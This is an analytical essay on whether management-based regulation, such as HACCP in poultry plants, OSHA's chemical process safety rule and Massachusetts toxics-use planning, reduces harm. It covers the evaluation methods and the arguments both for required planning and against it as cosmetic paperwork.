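# Does management-based regulation improve safety? The evidence and what it implies for AI

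## What management-based regulation is and how its effects are measured

Management-based regulation legally requires a firm to run its own safety process. The firm must study the hazards in its operations, write a plan to control them, monitor the results and revise the plan, but the law lets it decide most of what the plan contains. Governments have used this approach for food plants, chemical works, mines, railways and factories that handle toxic substances. Researchers have long asked whether requiring firms to plan for safety makes people safer, and the question has become more important now that lawmakers have begun to require something similar of companies that develop AI.

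The term comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work to which they apply. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions have outputs, some of which harm other people. A prescriptive standard applies to the acting stage and specifies the equipment a firm must use or the actions it must take. A performance standard applies to the output stage and sets a measurable result, but lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage and specifies the thinking and record-keeping a firm must do, but not the equipment or the result.

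### One hazard, three kinds of rule

Bacteria in chicken are a good example because one regulator drafted all three kinds of rule for them within about two years. *Salmonella* and similar bacteria reach the meat mainly through fecal contamination during slaughter, and inspectors cannot detect them by sight or smell. In 1995, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat and poultry, set out to fix this weakness in inspection.

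The prescriptive rule from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) would have required every slaughter plant to use at least one antimicrobial treatment and to hold raw poultry at 40°F or below until it left the building. Its performance standard required each plant to keep the share of carcasses contaminated with *Salmonella* below the national average found in a baseline survey, and FSIS did the testing. Its management-based rule required each plant to adopt HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a system in which the plant itself identifies the steps where it can control contamination, sets limits for those steps and monitors them.

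The final version, FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), kept the performance standard and HACCP and dropped the prescriptive parts. Comments on the chilling requirements show how a uniform rule can fail to fit different products and practices. Beef producers told FSIS that a beef carcass is too big to cool on the proposed schedule. Others pointed to customers who buy "hot pork" straight from slaughter, the kosher salting of poultry, and injuries from cutting very cold meat. Critics of the antimicrobial treatment requirement argued that the government did not need to choose a control for plants that had to meet a *Salmonella* limit and design their own controls. FSIS agreed, though it expected many plants to use the treatments anyway.

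Coglianese and Lazer offer a rough guide to when each kind of rule makes sense. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, a regulator can prescribe one solution for all of them. If the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation suits cases where firms differ and the harm is hard to measure. Chicken only partly fits this description, because plants differ but a laboratory can test for *Salmonella*. Testing allowed FSIS to impose a limit as well as a planning duty.

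A later classification adds a fourth kind of rule. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to the harm ("micro") or the harm as a whole ("macro"). The chicken examples below illustrate the four combinations.

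| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow target (micro)** | Prescriptive standard: treat every carcass with an antimicrobial | Performance standard: keep *Salmonella*-positive carcasses below a set share |
| **Broad target (macro)** | Management-based regulation: analyse all the plant's food hazards, then write and run a plan to control them | General duty or liability: sell no chicken that makes people ill, or pay when it does |

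The grid also clarifies some confusing terminology. Some regulators call management-based rules "performance-based", although such rules don't require any particular level of performance. The committee points out that they are also prescriptive in one respect, because a firm must do the hazard analysis even though it may choose its own controls.

### What HACCP requires

HACCP began in the 1960s, when NASA and the food company Pillsbury needed food free of crumbs and pathogens for space flight and devised a system with three principles. An American advisory committee expanded these to seven in 1992. Meat companies changed little until 1993, when undercooked beef patties from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain killed four children and made more than 700 people ill (Weinroth, Belk and Belk, 2018, *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*). FSIS proposed its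 rule in 1995.

The seven principles are easiest to follow in an imaginary chicken plant.

1. *Analyse the hazards.* The plant goes through its process and lists every biological, chemical or physical hazard that is reasonably likely to occur, with the measures that could prevent it. *Salmonella* growing on warm carcasses is one.
2. *Find the critical control points.* These are the steps at which the plant can prevent a hazard, remove it or cut it to an acceptable level. The chiller is an obvious candidate.
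3. *Set critical limits.* Each control point needs a maximum or minimum value, such as a carcass temperature of 40°F on leaving the chiller.
4. *Monitor.* A trained worker, or preferably a continuous sensor, checks the temperature against the limit.
5. *Plan the corrective action.* If the chiller runs warm, the plan already lays down what happens to the affected birds and how staff will find and fix the cause.
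6. *Keep records* of all of this, for the plant's own use and for inspectors.
7. *Verify.* The plant first validates the plan, meaning that it establishes on scientific or technical grounds that its limits are adequate to control the hazards. Afterwards it checks periodically that the system works as written, and reassesses it.

A plant does not need FSIS's approval before it starts. Inspectors later review the plan and its records, watch the work and take samples. A plant breaks the law if its plan falls short of the seven principles or if it ships contaminated food. FSIS lets plants base critical limits on experiments, scientific literature or the recommendations of recognised experts, so the evidence behind a limit can be much stronger in one plan than in another.

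### What process safety management requires

The chemical rule followed a series of disasters. In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, then investigated American producers and users of the chemical. It found that its standards dealt mostly with routine exposure and did not cover the precautions that prevent a large sudden release. In August 1985 a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. The preamble to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) lists later accidents, including one that killed 24 people at a Phillips 66 plant in October 1989 and one that killed 17 at an Arco Chemical plant in July 1990. In November 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to issue a rule and specified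 its minimum contents.

A programme of special inspections after the Institute accident turned OSHA against writing specifications for valves and tanks. The programme's final report found that such standards "tend to freeze technology" and recommended "performance-oriented standards" for the overall management of chemical production. The resulting rule sets no level of performance, which illustrates the confusion over labels.

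The process safety management (PSM) rule applies to a plant that holds a threshold quantity of a listed chemical (1,500 pounds for chlorine) or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. The current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, has fourteen elements. The employer first compiles written information on the chemicals, equipment and process, including safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure.

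The next step is the process hazard analysis, which is the core of the rule. The team that carries it out must include an employee with experience of the process and someone who knows the analytical method. The employer picks the method from a list. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, the team goes through the process piece by piece and considers what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature strayed from the design. In a fault tree analysis, the team works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Whatever the method, the team must consider past incidents that could have become catastrophes, what happens when safeguards fail, where buildings stand, and human factors. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations, document how, and have a team update the analysis at least every five years.

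Most of the other elements carry the analysis into daily work:

- The employer writes operating procedures for start-up, normal running and emergency shutdown, and certifies every year that they are current.
- Operators get refresher training at least every three years. Contractors' employees need training too, and the plant must look into a contractor's safety record before hiring.
- Maintenance staff inspect and test vessels, pipes, relief devices and alarms. Welding near the process requires a permit.
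- Any change to chemicals, equipment or procedures, apart from like-for-like replacement, needs a written assessment first, and significant modifications need a safety review before start-up.
- An investigation starts within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so.
- The employer audits its own compliance at least every three years.

The remaining requirements cover consultation with employees, emergency planning and access to trade secrets for the people doing the analysis. The rule sets no maximum risk, but it is partly prescriptive because the employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which come from detailed industry codes.

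### What the Massachusetts law requires

Pollution-prevention planning has a more political origin. In the early 1980s a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases came to light in Woburn, Massachusetts, and many residents blamed toxic contamination. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how public concern strengthened the state's environmental groups, and how by the late 1980s one of them, MassPIRG, seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated a compromise to avoid the bans, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, which the legislature approved unanimously. By 2006 fourteen states had similar laws.

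The Act covers facilities in certain industries that have at least ten full-time employees and use a listed chemical above a threshold amount. Firms plan on a two-year cycle. Six months before the deadline, the firm notifies all its employees and asks them for ideas. It writes a management policy statement on toxics. Then, for each production unit, it charts the process, accounts for how much of the chemical goes in and how much comes out as waste or emissions, and works out what using the chemical costs. It lists ways to use less: a safer substitute, a redesigned product, modernised equipment, better maintenance, or recycling within the process. It evaluates these options on technical and economic grounds, decides which to adopt, and draws up a schedule.

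The Massachusetts Legislature's *Toxics use reduction plans*, a section of the Act, requires a state-certified planner to certify that the plan meets the state's criteria. The planner can be an employee of the firm, since some certificates cover only the planner's own employer's facilities. The firm keeps the full plan, which state inspectors can see but the public cannot. The state receives a summary, and the public can read all of it except any confidential parts.

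Under the Massachusetts law, the decision to carry out any option is "solely up to the facility", according to the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxics Use Reduction Plan and Plan Update Guidance* (2024). A firm that rejects an option it found feasible and affordable must explain why, and a firm that abandons its own schedule must explain that in its next plan. By contrast, a meat plant must run its HACCP system, and a chemical plant must implement its operating procedures. The Massachusetts law is therefore a closer test than HACCP or PSM of whether analysis alone changes what firms do.

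### Compliance, conduct and harm

Saying that a rule worked can mean that firms complied with it, that their conduct changed, or that harm fell. In the chicken plant, an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon by reading the plan and the temperature logs. It is harder to find out whether the chiller runs colder than it did before the rule, and harder still to find out whether fewer people fall ill.

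A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A poultry plant that has always chilled its birds properly can comply fully by writing down what it already does, without changing anything. Another plant can spend heavily on controlling a hazard that was never making anyone ill. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rule. Most of the available evidence concerns compliance, which is the least informative about safety, because the rules require plants to produce plans and logs, but nobody automatically counts the illnesses a plant prevented.

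Researchers often measure a proxy, such as contamination instead of illness. They must then make the large assumption that changes in the proxy reflect changes in harm. When FSIS estimated the benefits of its 1996 rule, it assumed that illness would fall in proportion to bacteria. It also acknowledged that it did not know enough to predict how far the rule would reduce bacteria. It instead calculated that the benefits would cover the costs if bacteria fell by 15 to 17 percent, using its low estimate of the benefits at stake, or by 4 to 5 percent, using its high estimate.

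### Estimating an effect

To measure a rule's effect, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. Difference-in-differences estimates that outcome using firms the rule did not cover. Suppose one state passes a planning law and its neighbour does not, and average toxic releases per plant change as follows (the figures are invented).

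| | Before (pounds) | After (pounds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 100,000 | 70,000 | −30,000 |
| State without it | 90,000 | 72,000 | −18,000 |

Releases fell by 30,000 pounds per plant in the state with the law, but they also fell by 18,000 in the neighbouring state. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes: −30,000 − (−18,000) = −12,000 pounds per plant. This assumes that, without the law, releases in both states would have fallen by the same number of pounds. If they would instead have fallen by the same *percentage*, 20 percent, plants in the first state would have ended at 80,000 pounds, and the estimated effect would be a reduction of 10,000 pounds. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this kind of policy variation to evaluate state pollution-prevention programmes.

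A national rule that covers a whole industry leaves no unregulated neighbour. Researchers then fall back on interrupted time series, in which the industry's own past supplies the comparison. Say the share of chickens with *Salmonella* runs 20, 19, 18 and 17 percent in the four years before a rule, and 14, 13 and 12 percent in the three years after. Comparing the averages gives a fall of 5.5 points. But the share was already dropping by a point a year, and that trend would have reached 16, 15 and 14 percent without any rule. The estimated effect is 2 points. The usual equation is

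Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where Y is the outcome in year t, T is the first year of the rule, and D is 0 before the rule and 1 from then on. The old trend is b. The rule's immediate effect is c (here −2), and d is any change in the slope afterwards (here zero). Official claims often skip this step. In 2021 FSIS attributed to its reforms a 56 percent drop in *Salmonella* on broiler carcasses, The National Law Review reported, and a percentage like that means little until somebody sets it against the trend.

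Both methods also need the harm to happen often enough to count, which is a serious difficulty for rules against rare catastrophes.

### What can go wrong

The most common problem is trends that began before the regulation. Difference-in-differences removes a trend that both groups share, but not one specific to the regulated group. Massachusetts passed its law because environmental activists there were strong, and the same pressure might have pushed local firms to cut toxic chemicals without any law. Checking whether the two groups had parallel trends before the law helps, but it cannot prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without the law.

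Firms also sometimes act before a rule requires them to. Many larger meat plants had adopted HACCP before FSIS required it, and the American Petroleum Institute published its own recommended practice for managing process hazards in 1990, two years before OSHA's rule. If firms acted early because they expected the rule, it will look less effective than it was. The start date can also be unclear. OSHA gave plants until May 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses and accepted analyses dating back to May 1987, so an analyst who looks for a sharp change in 1992 may be looking at the wrong year.

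Chance has the opposite effect, making these rules look more effective than they are. Governments tend to write them after disasters, and an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one, with or without new rules.

Other rules that start at the same time are harder to account for. FSIS phased in HACCP by plant size, in January of 1998, 1999 and 2000, so researchers can compare large plants already under the rule with small ones still waiting. But each plant had to start meeting FSIS's *Salmonella* limit on the same day it had to adopt HACCP. If contamination fell, either rule could be responsible, and no statistical method can separate the effects of two rules that always start together. Regulators usually combine requirements for management systems with narrower rules aimed at particular risks, according to the National Academies. Massachusetts, too, requires annual reports on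 toxic chemicals as well as plans, and reporting alone might change behaviour.

Finally, a rule can change the count without changing the harm. A chemical plant that begins to investigate every near miss will record more of them, so it may look more dangerous even as it becomes safer. Reporting thresholds can have the opposite effect and make a rule look more effective than it is. Massachusetts firms report a chemical only when their use exceeds the threshold, which for toluene can be 10,000 pounds a year. If a plant cuts its toluene use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, it no longer reports the chemical, and the state's reported total falls by 10,500 pounds even though the plant uses only 1,000 pounds less.

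## The case that required safety processes reduce harm

Coglianese and Lazer set out the main case for management-based regulation in 2003. Their argument applies only to industries where firms differ and harm is hard to measure. It is easiest to follow for chemical plants, which meet both conditions more fully than chicken plants do.

### Where the other kinds of rule fail

Large accidents often result from the way parts of a system interact rather than from a single faulty part. A plant may have a sound tank, a working alarm and a competent night shift, and still have a release because the alarm rings in a room that is empty at night. A regulator can write a standard for the tank or the alarm, but Coglianese argues in *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* that it is much harder to write one for how they interact, because even firms with similar technology put it together differently.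 Coglianese counts more than 25,000 facilities under OSHA's process safety rule and more than 70,000 under a similar rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Coglianese and Nash use research laboratories as a more extreme example. Students and staff run many different experiments, which produce a variety of chemical wastes, and the experiments keep changing. To prescribe the right precautions for each laboratory, a regulator would need very detailed information and would have to keep collecting it.

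Performance standards are hard to apply to catastrophes because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major release each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance (the figures are invented). Over ten years, the safer plant has a 99 percent chance of a clean record, and the more dangerous one has a 90 percent chance. A regulator who judged them by their accidents would usually rate them the same, and the first accident to separate their records might kill someone. Food poisoning is common enough to count, but it is hard to trace to a particular plant because food can also pick up bacteria in storage or in a kitchen.

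Coglianese accepts that a firm has reasons to prevent an explosion at its own plant and can expect lawsuits if it harms the neighbours, but doubts that these incentives are enough. The firm's own losses and the damages it pays may be less than the total harm, and managers may give too little thought to an accident that most of them will never see.

### How a required plan could make a plant safer

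A regulator that can't specify the right equipment or a measurable result can still require a firm to look for its own hazards. This leaves decisions to "those who possess the most information about risks and potential control methods", as Coglianese and Lazer put it (quoted by Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*). Coglianese expects plans written on site to be more cost-effective than anything the government would impose, and suggests, plausibly but without offering evidence, that staff may be more willing to follow rules their own firm wrote.

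At least one large company has approached the same problem in the same way. In the late 1990s Ford was trying to coordinate 140 manufacturing sites under the environmental laws of 26 countries. Coglianese and Nash explain that it required every plant to follow the same management practices, rather than imposing uniform equipment or emissions limits. It later extended the requirement to its main suppliers. Ford had its own money at stake, so its choice is some evidence that the information problem is real, though it doesn't show whether the factories became cleaner.

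When companies are required to search for problems, they may also find cheap improvements that managers had overlooked. At the manufacturer 3M, one bad batch of adhesive could spoil a whole storage tank. A faster quality test cut hazardous waste by 10 tons a year at almost no cost and saved more than $200,000 a year, according to Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. A manager could plausibly find a similar problem through the process charts and waste accounts that Massachusetts requires.

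Required safety processes can also bring hazards to the attention of people who can fix them. An operator may have known for years that a valve sticks without ever meeting anyone who could pay to replace it. That operator can raise the problem as a member of the hazard analysis team that OSHA requires, and the employer then has to address it in writing. Coglianese and Nash suggest that a firm's environmental record depends partly on factors such as which professionals attend key meetings and what managers monitor and reward.

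Records let people learn from what happened when they were not watching. A log of chiller temperatures can reveal a slow drift that no single reading would show, and an inspector can use it to check the days between visits. Published records also let outsiders see how a firm performs. After a 1986 law made American firms publish their toxic releases, some managers were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the EPA's list of polluters, and their firms began to set goals and train staff. Measurement changed behaviour here, but because the figures were public, embarrassment may have mattered more than the measuring.

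These mechanisms all assume that management affects harm and that an outsider can improve management by requiring it. The first assumption has decent support. Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which Coglianese and Nash summarise, found better environmental results at firms whose managers were committed and systematic.

The second assumption is harder to test. Many studies find lower emissions at firms with formal environmental management systems, but the managers who adopt these systems might already have been committed to cutting pollution. Some studies find no benefit. One British comparison that Coglianese and Nash cite found that facilities with these systems did better on record-keeping and training but had no fewer accidents.

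Firms that adopt a management system because a customer insists on it are a closer parallel to regulation. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities in four industries. Facilities that had adopted a system under a customer's mandate reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than those without one. There was no significant difference in air and water emissions, which were already regulated. This fits the idea that requiring firms to look for problems helps most in areas where they weren't already required to look, although the plants reported their own results.

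### Why a firm would need a mandate to save money

The search mechanism has an obvious weakness, which is that a firm should already have made any cheap change that would save it money. Economists often make the same argument about profitable opportunities in general.

Porter and van der Linde reply that companies do miss profitable opportunities, because they have limited attention and incomplete information. Their main evidence is Green Lights, an EPA programme in which firms promised to examine their electricity use and received advice in return. Nearly 80 percent of the reported lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years. However, these firms had volunteered, and the figure covers only upgrades they reported, so it leaves out any firm that searched and found nothing worth doing.

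Many of Porter and van der Linde's other examples involve firms that were forced to change. After regulators required Dow Chemical to close its evaporation ponds, the company spent $250,000 redesigning a process and saved $2.4 million a year. The electronics firm Raytheon found a better way to clean circuit boards after a treaty and a statute required it to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, something its scientists had at first thought impossible. These cases suggest that firms find savings when they have to change. A law that only requires a plan does not force them to change, and Porter and van der Linde argue that strict rules produce more innovation than lax ones. They also think that rules for gathering information can help without mandating any reduction in pollution, but that is a small part of their case.

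Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) answered in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that such savings are special cases. According to *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their article, the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the estimated savings were less than $2 billion. This is strong evidence against the claim that regulation generally pays for itself. It does less damage to the case for management-based regulation, which requires only that some improvements have been overlooked, and writing a plan costs far less than building a treatment plant.

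Coglianese and Lazer's better answer is that searching costs money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a study of a plant costs $20,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a change that would save the firm $60,000 and spare the neighbours $40,000 of harm. The firm's expected gain is a quarter of $60,000, or $15,000, which is less than the study costs, so it sensibly doesn't search. The expected benefit to the firm and its neighbours together is $25,000, which is more than the study costs. If the law requires the study, the firm loses $5,000 on average and society as a whole gains $5,000.

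This explains how a duty to plan could work without any duty to act. Once the firm has paid for the study, it will make any profitable change it finds, in this case to gain the $60,000. But supporters who rely on this explanation can't also say that the mandate costs firms nothing. The explanation also covers only changes that pay for themselves. If the study instead finds a repair that would cost the firm $10,000 and save the neighbours $40,000, a firm that cares only about profit won't make it. Many safety measures are probably like that, unless the firm's own accident losses or legal liability make them worth paying for.

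*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) also reviews less rational reasons that economists have suggested for missed savings. Managers may dislike risk, stick to habits, or keep putting off an investment because its costs come now and its benefits later. They may also exaggerate the cost of new technology to their bosses. A planning duty would make exaggeration harder by requiring a written account of costs, and its deadline would force busy managers to do the analysis. But it wouldn't stop them from postponing the investment itself.

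New York City's Local Law 87, which requires energy audits of buildings, provides an unusually clean test of whether a required search finds anything. The city in effect assigned the year of each building's audit at random, so keen owners could not choose to go first. Kontokosta, Spiegel-Feld and Papadopoulos, in *The impact of mandatory energy audits on building energy use*, studied 3,981 buildings and found that energy use fell by about 2.5 percent in apartment buildings and 4.9 percent in offices. The law also requires owners to tune up existing equipment, so the audits may not account for the whole reduction. Required searches do seem to find some worthwhile improvements, but not many, even where the improvements cut somebody's energy bill. I would expect a requirement only to plan to achieve less where the improvement only costs money.

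### Choices in designing the rule

Legislators who accept that required safety processes reduce harm still have to decide whether to require firms to write safety plans, to act on them, or both. Firms that must carry out their plans have a reason to write ones that commit them to little, while firms that don't have to can write ambitious plans and ignore them.

Regulators must also decide how specific to be. Coglianese and Nash note that some state pollution laws call for little more than "appropriate" plans, while other rules set detailed criteria. Firms can easily meet a vague duty with a vague plan, but more detailed criteria require the regulator to have more of the knowledge it was assumed to lack.

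Approval raises the same difficulty. FSIS lets a meat plant start without approving its plan, and Massachusetts relies on a certified planner who may be on the firm's payroll. A regulator could approve every plan itself, but it would have to know each plant well enough to recognise a bad plan. Coglianese and Lazer concede more generally that where technical or performance standards are hard to set, good management also tends to be hard to define.

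Somebody has to check that the firm is doing what it should. Government agencies may not have enough inspectors, and firms usually pay their own private auditors. Howard Kunreuther, Shelley Metzenbaum and Peter Schmeidler have proposed pilot studies of compulsory insurance, in which the insurer would inspect the plant and recover the cost through premiums. Because an insurer pays the claims, it has a stronger interest than most auditors in finding hazards. The law can also open records to the public or give local groups a role in planning, though these groups often lack the technical expertise to contribute much.

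Coglianese and Nash's paper draws on a Harvard conference whose participants wanted these schemes to have clear goals, adequate incentives and reliable measures of performance. The last requirement is awkward because a regulator that can reliably measure a firm's performance could often set a performance standard instead. Partial measures, such as how quickly a plant repairs faulty alarms, may still be useful where nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

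### What the evidence should show if the case is right

Supporters of management-based regulation make modest claims for it. Coglianese and Nash think its results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make it the mainstay of environmental protection. A chapter in the OECD's *Risk and Regulatory Policy* concludes that such rules can lead firms to change their behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that they reduce harm. Still, the theory has several implications that researchers can check.

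Requiring safety processes should bring larger gains in industries whose plants differ from one another. Where plants are alike, a regulator can prescribe the best fix for all of them, and firms can copy it from each other without much analysis of their own.

Requiring firms to plan should reduce harm somewhat even where they don't have to carry out their plans, as Bennear found for toxic releases in *Are management-based regulations effective?*. Most of the reduction should come from cheap changes that save money, such as better maintenance or less wasted material. The requirement should affect big capital projects much less, since planning doesn't make an unprofitable project profitable.

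If firms renew their plans, the gains should last. Later rounds may find less than the first because firms have already made the easy improvements, but harm should stay lower than it would otherwise have been. If harm climbs back while firms keep filing plans, the first round probably brought a brief increase in attention and little lasting change.

Supporters also expect some effects to be late or hard to see. Information may take years to reach the engineers who design the next product or production line, and many small improvements spread across a plant may not show up in any single measure. Both points are reasonable, but together they could excuse almost any disappointing result. A fairer test is whether, after two or three rounds of planning, covered plants have made more low-cost improvements than similar plants that were not required to look for them. If they haven't, there is serious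 reason to doubt the search mechanism.

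## The case that they produce paperwork, or work only under pressure

Sceptics expect a firm that must run a safety process to produce the documents and change little else, because documents cost less than safe conduct and are easier to inspect. Their argument doesn't assume that firms are dishonest or regulators lazy.

### Why firms supply documents and regulators accept them

Suppose a chicken plant can write and maintain a hazard plan for $20,000 a year, and can prevent most contamination by slowing its line, which costs $300,000 a year (the figures are invented). The fine for each failure is $100,000. An inspector has a 90 percent chance of noticing a missing plan but only a 5 percent chance of catching a line that runs too fast. The expected fine for having no plan is $90,000, so the plant writes one. The expected fine for running the line too fast is $5,000, so the plant doesn't slow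 it, and contamination stays the same.

Inspectors have reasons to accept the paperwork as sufficient. They can easily defend a finding that the plan covers all seven HACCP principles if the plant objects, but judging the controls themselves takes knowledge that regulators often lack. This is a reason to doubt management-based rules, because regulators use them mainly when they lack that knowledge.

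*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) makes a similar argument about American corporate law. In many fields, a company can reduce or escape liability for its employees' misconduct by showing that it had an "effective" compliance programme, which might include an ethics code, staff training and a complaints procedure. Courts can't easily tell whether a programme works, and any company can copy the visible features of one that does. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore lower its penalties while breaking the law as often as before. Managers may also prefer a weak programme because they gain from the misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. Krawiec accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, but even their firms add extra procedures because they fear looking worse than their competitors in court.

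In one case Krawiec cites, an employee of the supermarket chain Publix complained informally about sexual harassment to three managers. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that these complaints did not put the company on notice, because the employee had not used the channels named in its written policy.

Edelman (2016), a sociologist of law, explains in *Working Law* how courts came to reason this way. American civil rights statutes banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, grievance procedures and training, which spread from firm to firm until they looked like normal good practice. Judges then began to treat these measures as evidence of fair treatment, whether or not they made treatment fairer. Employers had in effect helped write the standard by which courts judged them. Something similar could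 happen with safety plans if the law requires only an "appropriate" plan and the regulator learns what is appropriate from the plans firms submit.

Coglianese and Lazer would leave the details to firms because firms know most about their own hazards. Krawiec compares a vague law to an incomplete contract, in which one party gets to fill in the missing terms later. This is a problem for Coglianese and Lazer's approach because the firm filling in the terms gains the most from a lenient reading, even though it may well know the most about the hazards.

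The accounting scholar Michael Power described the inspector's side of the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors often could not judge the quality of medical care or teaching directly, so they examined the organisation's system for controlling quality instead. Power called these audits "rituals of verification" because they reassured people whether or not they revealed anything about the underlying work. Sometimes an organisation sets up a separate office to satisfy the auditors and carries on as before. In other cases the auditing changes the work itself, as staff concentrate on whatever leaves a record. The second outcome is worse for safety, because an operator filling in a log is not watching the chiller. Power was interpreting a broad social change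 and did not estimate how often either outcome occurs. He later gave a self-critical account of how the thesis came about in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022).

Krawiec does review measurements, but few are strong. More than 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code, but when Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they could not name specific occasions when the code had changed their behaviour. Krawiec found only three large studies of the fuller programmes that US sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that the programmes deterred violations. In one, Marie McKendall and colleagues found that companies with more of the recommended features had *more* wilful and repeat workplace-safety violations. The researchers suspected that some companies were using the programmes as cover, but companies may instead have strengthened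 their programmes because they were in trouble with OSHA.

These studies give reason to doubt ethics codes and training sessions. They are weaker evidence about hazard analysis, which has engineers examine particular valves and tanks instead of telling employees to behave well.

### What studies of environmental management systems found

Environmental management systems are a closer comparison. Under ISO 14001, an international standard for these systems, a plant writes an environmental policy, sets goals, assigns responsibility, trains its workers and audits its own progress. Many plants pay an outside body to certify the system. The standard doesn't set pollution limits, so researchers can ask whether plants that follow it pollute less.

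*Environmental Management Systems*, a report to the EPA by Lave and Hendrickson, compared toxic releases, common air pollutants, hazardous waste and legal compliance at all 50 car assembly plants in the United States, before and after some of them were certified. Emissions and waste fell across the industry between 1993 and 2001, but certified plants did virtually no better than the others, and their progress did not speed up after certification. Certified plants also faced more enforcement actions. The researchers suggest that work on the management system may have displaced work on meeting legal requirements.

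The same project included interviews at nine multinational companies, which help explain the result. The companies' systems mostly held data that regulators already required, and managers outside the environmental department rarely asked for it. The standard frameworks did not require the most useful elements, such as detailed process maps and tools for assessing future risks. A law requiring them might achieve more than ISO 14001 does, and the Massachusetts planning law does require firms to chart their processes.

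The car-plant result is weaker evidence against the supporters' case than it first appears. The theory predicts small gains at assembly plants because they resemble one another and already face extensive environmental regulation. A comparison of 50 plants could also miss a modest effect.

The British comparison that Coglianese and Nash cite covers many more sites and a wider range of industries. The Environment Agency's *Environmental Management Systems & Operator Performance at Sites Regulated under Integrated Pollution Control* (2003) compared 843 industrial sites, which the agency's inspectors had rated from 1 to 5 on several aspects of performance. Certified sites scored better on record-keeping and training, and also on maintenance, knowledge of their permits and the running of the process, but not on incidents, complaints and breaches. They were also no less likely to face enforcement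 action, although the researchers could match only 55 enforcement cases to sites in the survey.

In the same data, a site's scores for records, maintenance and training were only very weakly related to its score for incidents and breaches, so an inspector could predict little about whether a site would have an accident from how well organised it was on paper. Chance may be part of the reason, since even a well-run site can have a bad year and a badly run one can avoid accidents by luck.

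Total scores rose faster at certified sites, by 1.00 point a year under ISO 14001 and 0.56 under EMAS, compared with 0.26 at sites without a certified system. EMAS is a more demanding European scheme that also requires public reporting. But most of the total consists of procedural ratings, and it appears to include points for holding the certificate, so the faster improvement may be in paperwork. Dahlström (2003), reporting the research in a journal, concluded that regulators should give certified systems only limited credit, partly because they make it easier for a site to supply the information a regulator needs.

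Other researchers have found better results, and by 2006 Coglianese and Nash thought the weight of the evidence had moved in favour of these systems. Some of that evidence, including surveys in Pennsylvania and Mexico, comes from managers reporting on their own plants and deserves little weight. Studies of recorded emissions are more persuasive. In a sample of Fortune 500 firms, those with management systems released less toxic pollution per unit of output, and the association was strongest among firms whose releases were large for their size. American facilities certified to ISO 14001 cut harmful air emissions by more than uncertified ones and complied more fully with the Clean Air Act, the opposite of the pattern in the car plants.

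### Why self-selection makes these studies hard to read

An invented example shows how badly a comparison can mislead when committed managers are the likeliest to adopt a system. Of 100 plants, 50 have committed managers and release 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals each, and the other 50 release 100,000 pounds each. The management system has no effect at all. If 40 of the committed plants adopt it and only 10 of the others do, the results look like this:

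| | Committed plants | Other plants | Average release (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the system | 40 | 10 | 68,000 |
| Did not adopt it | 10 | 40 | 92,000 |

Adopters release 24,000 pounds less on average, entirely because those who adopt the system are more committed to begin with. If a government required the system everywhere because of these figures, nothing would improve, because the law would make everyone else do the paperwork but wouldn't make them more committed.

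Comparing changes over time doesn't solve the problem if managers adopt a system just when they decide to clean up. Coglianese and Nash give the example of Louisiana-Pacific, a wood products company. After adopting a management system, one of its plants found a way to recycle wood chips, which reduced waste and saved money. But the company had introduced the system after the EPA sued it over unlawful air releases, so the lawsuit may have done more than the system to bring about the improvement.

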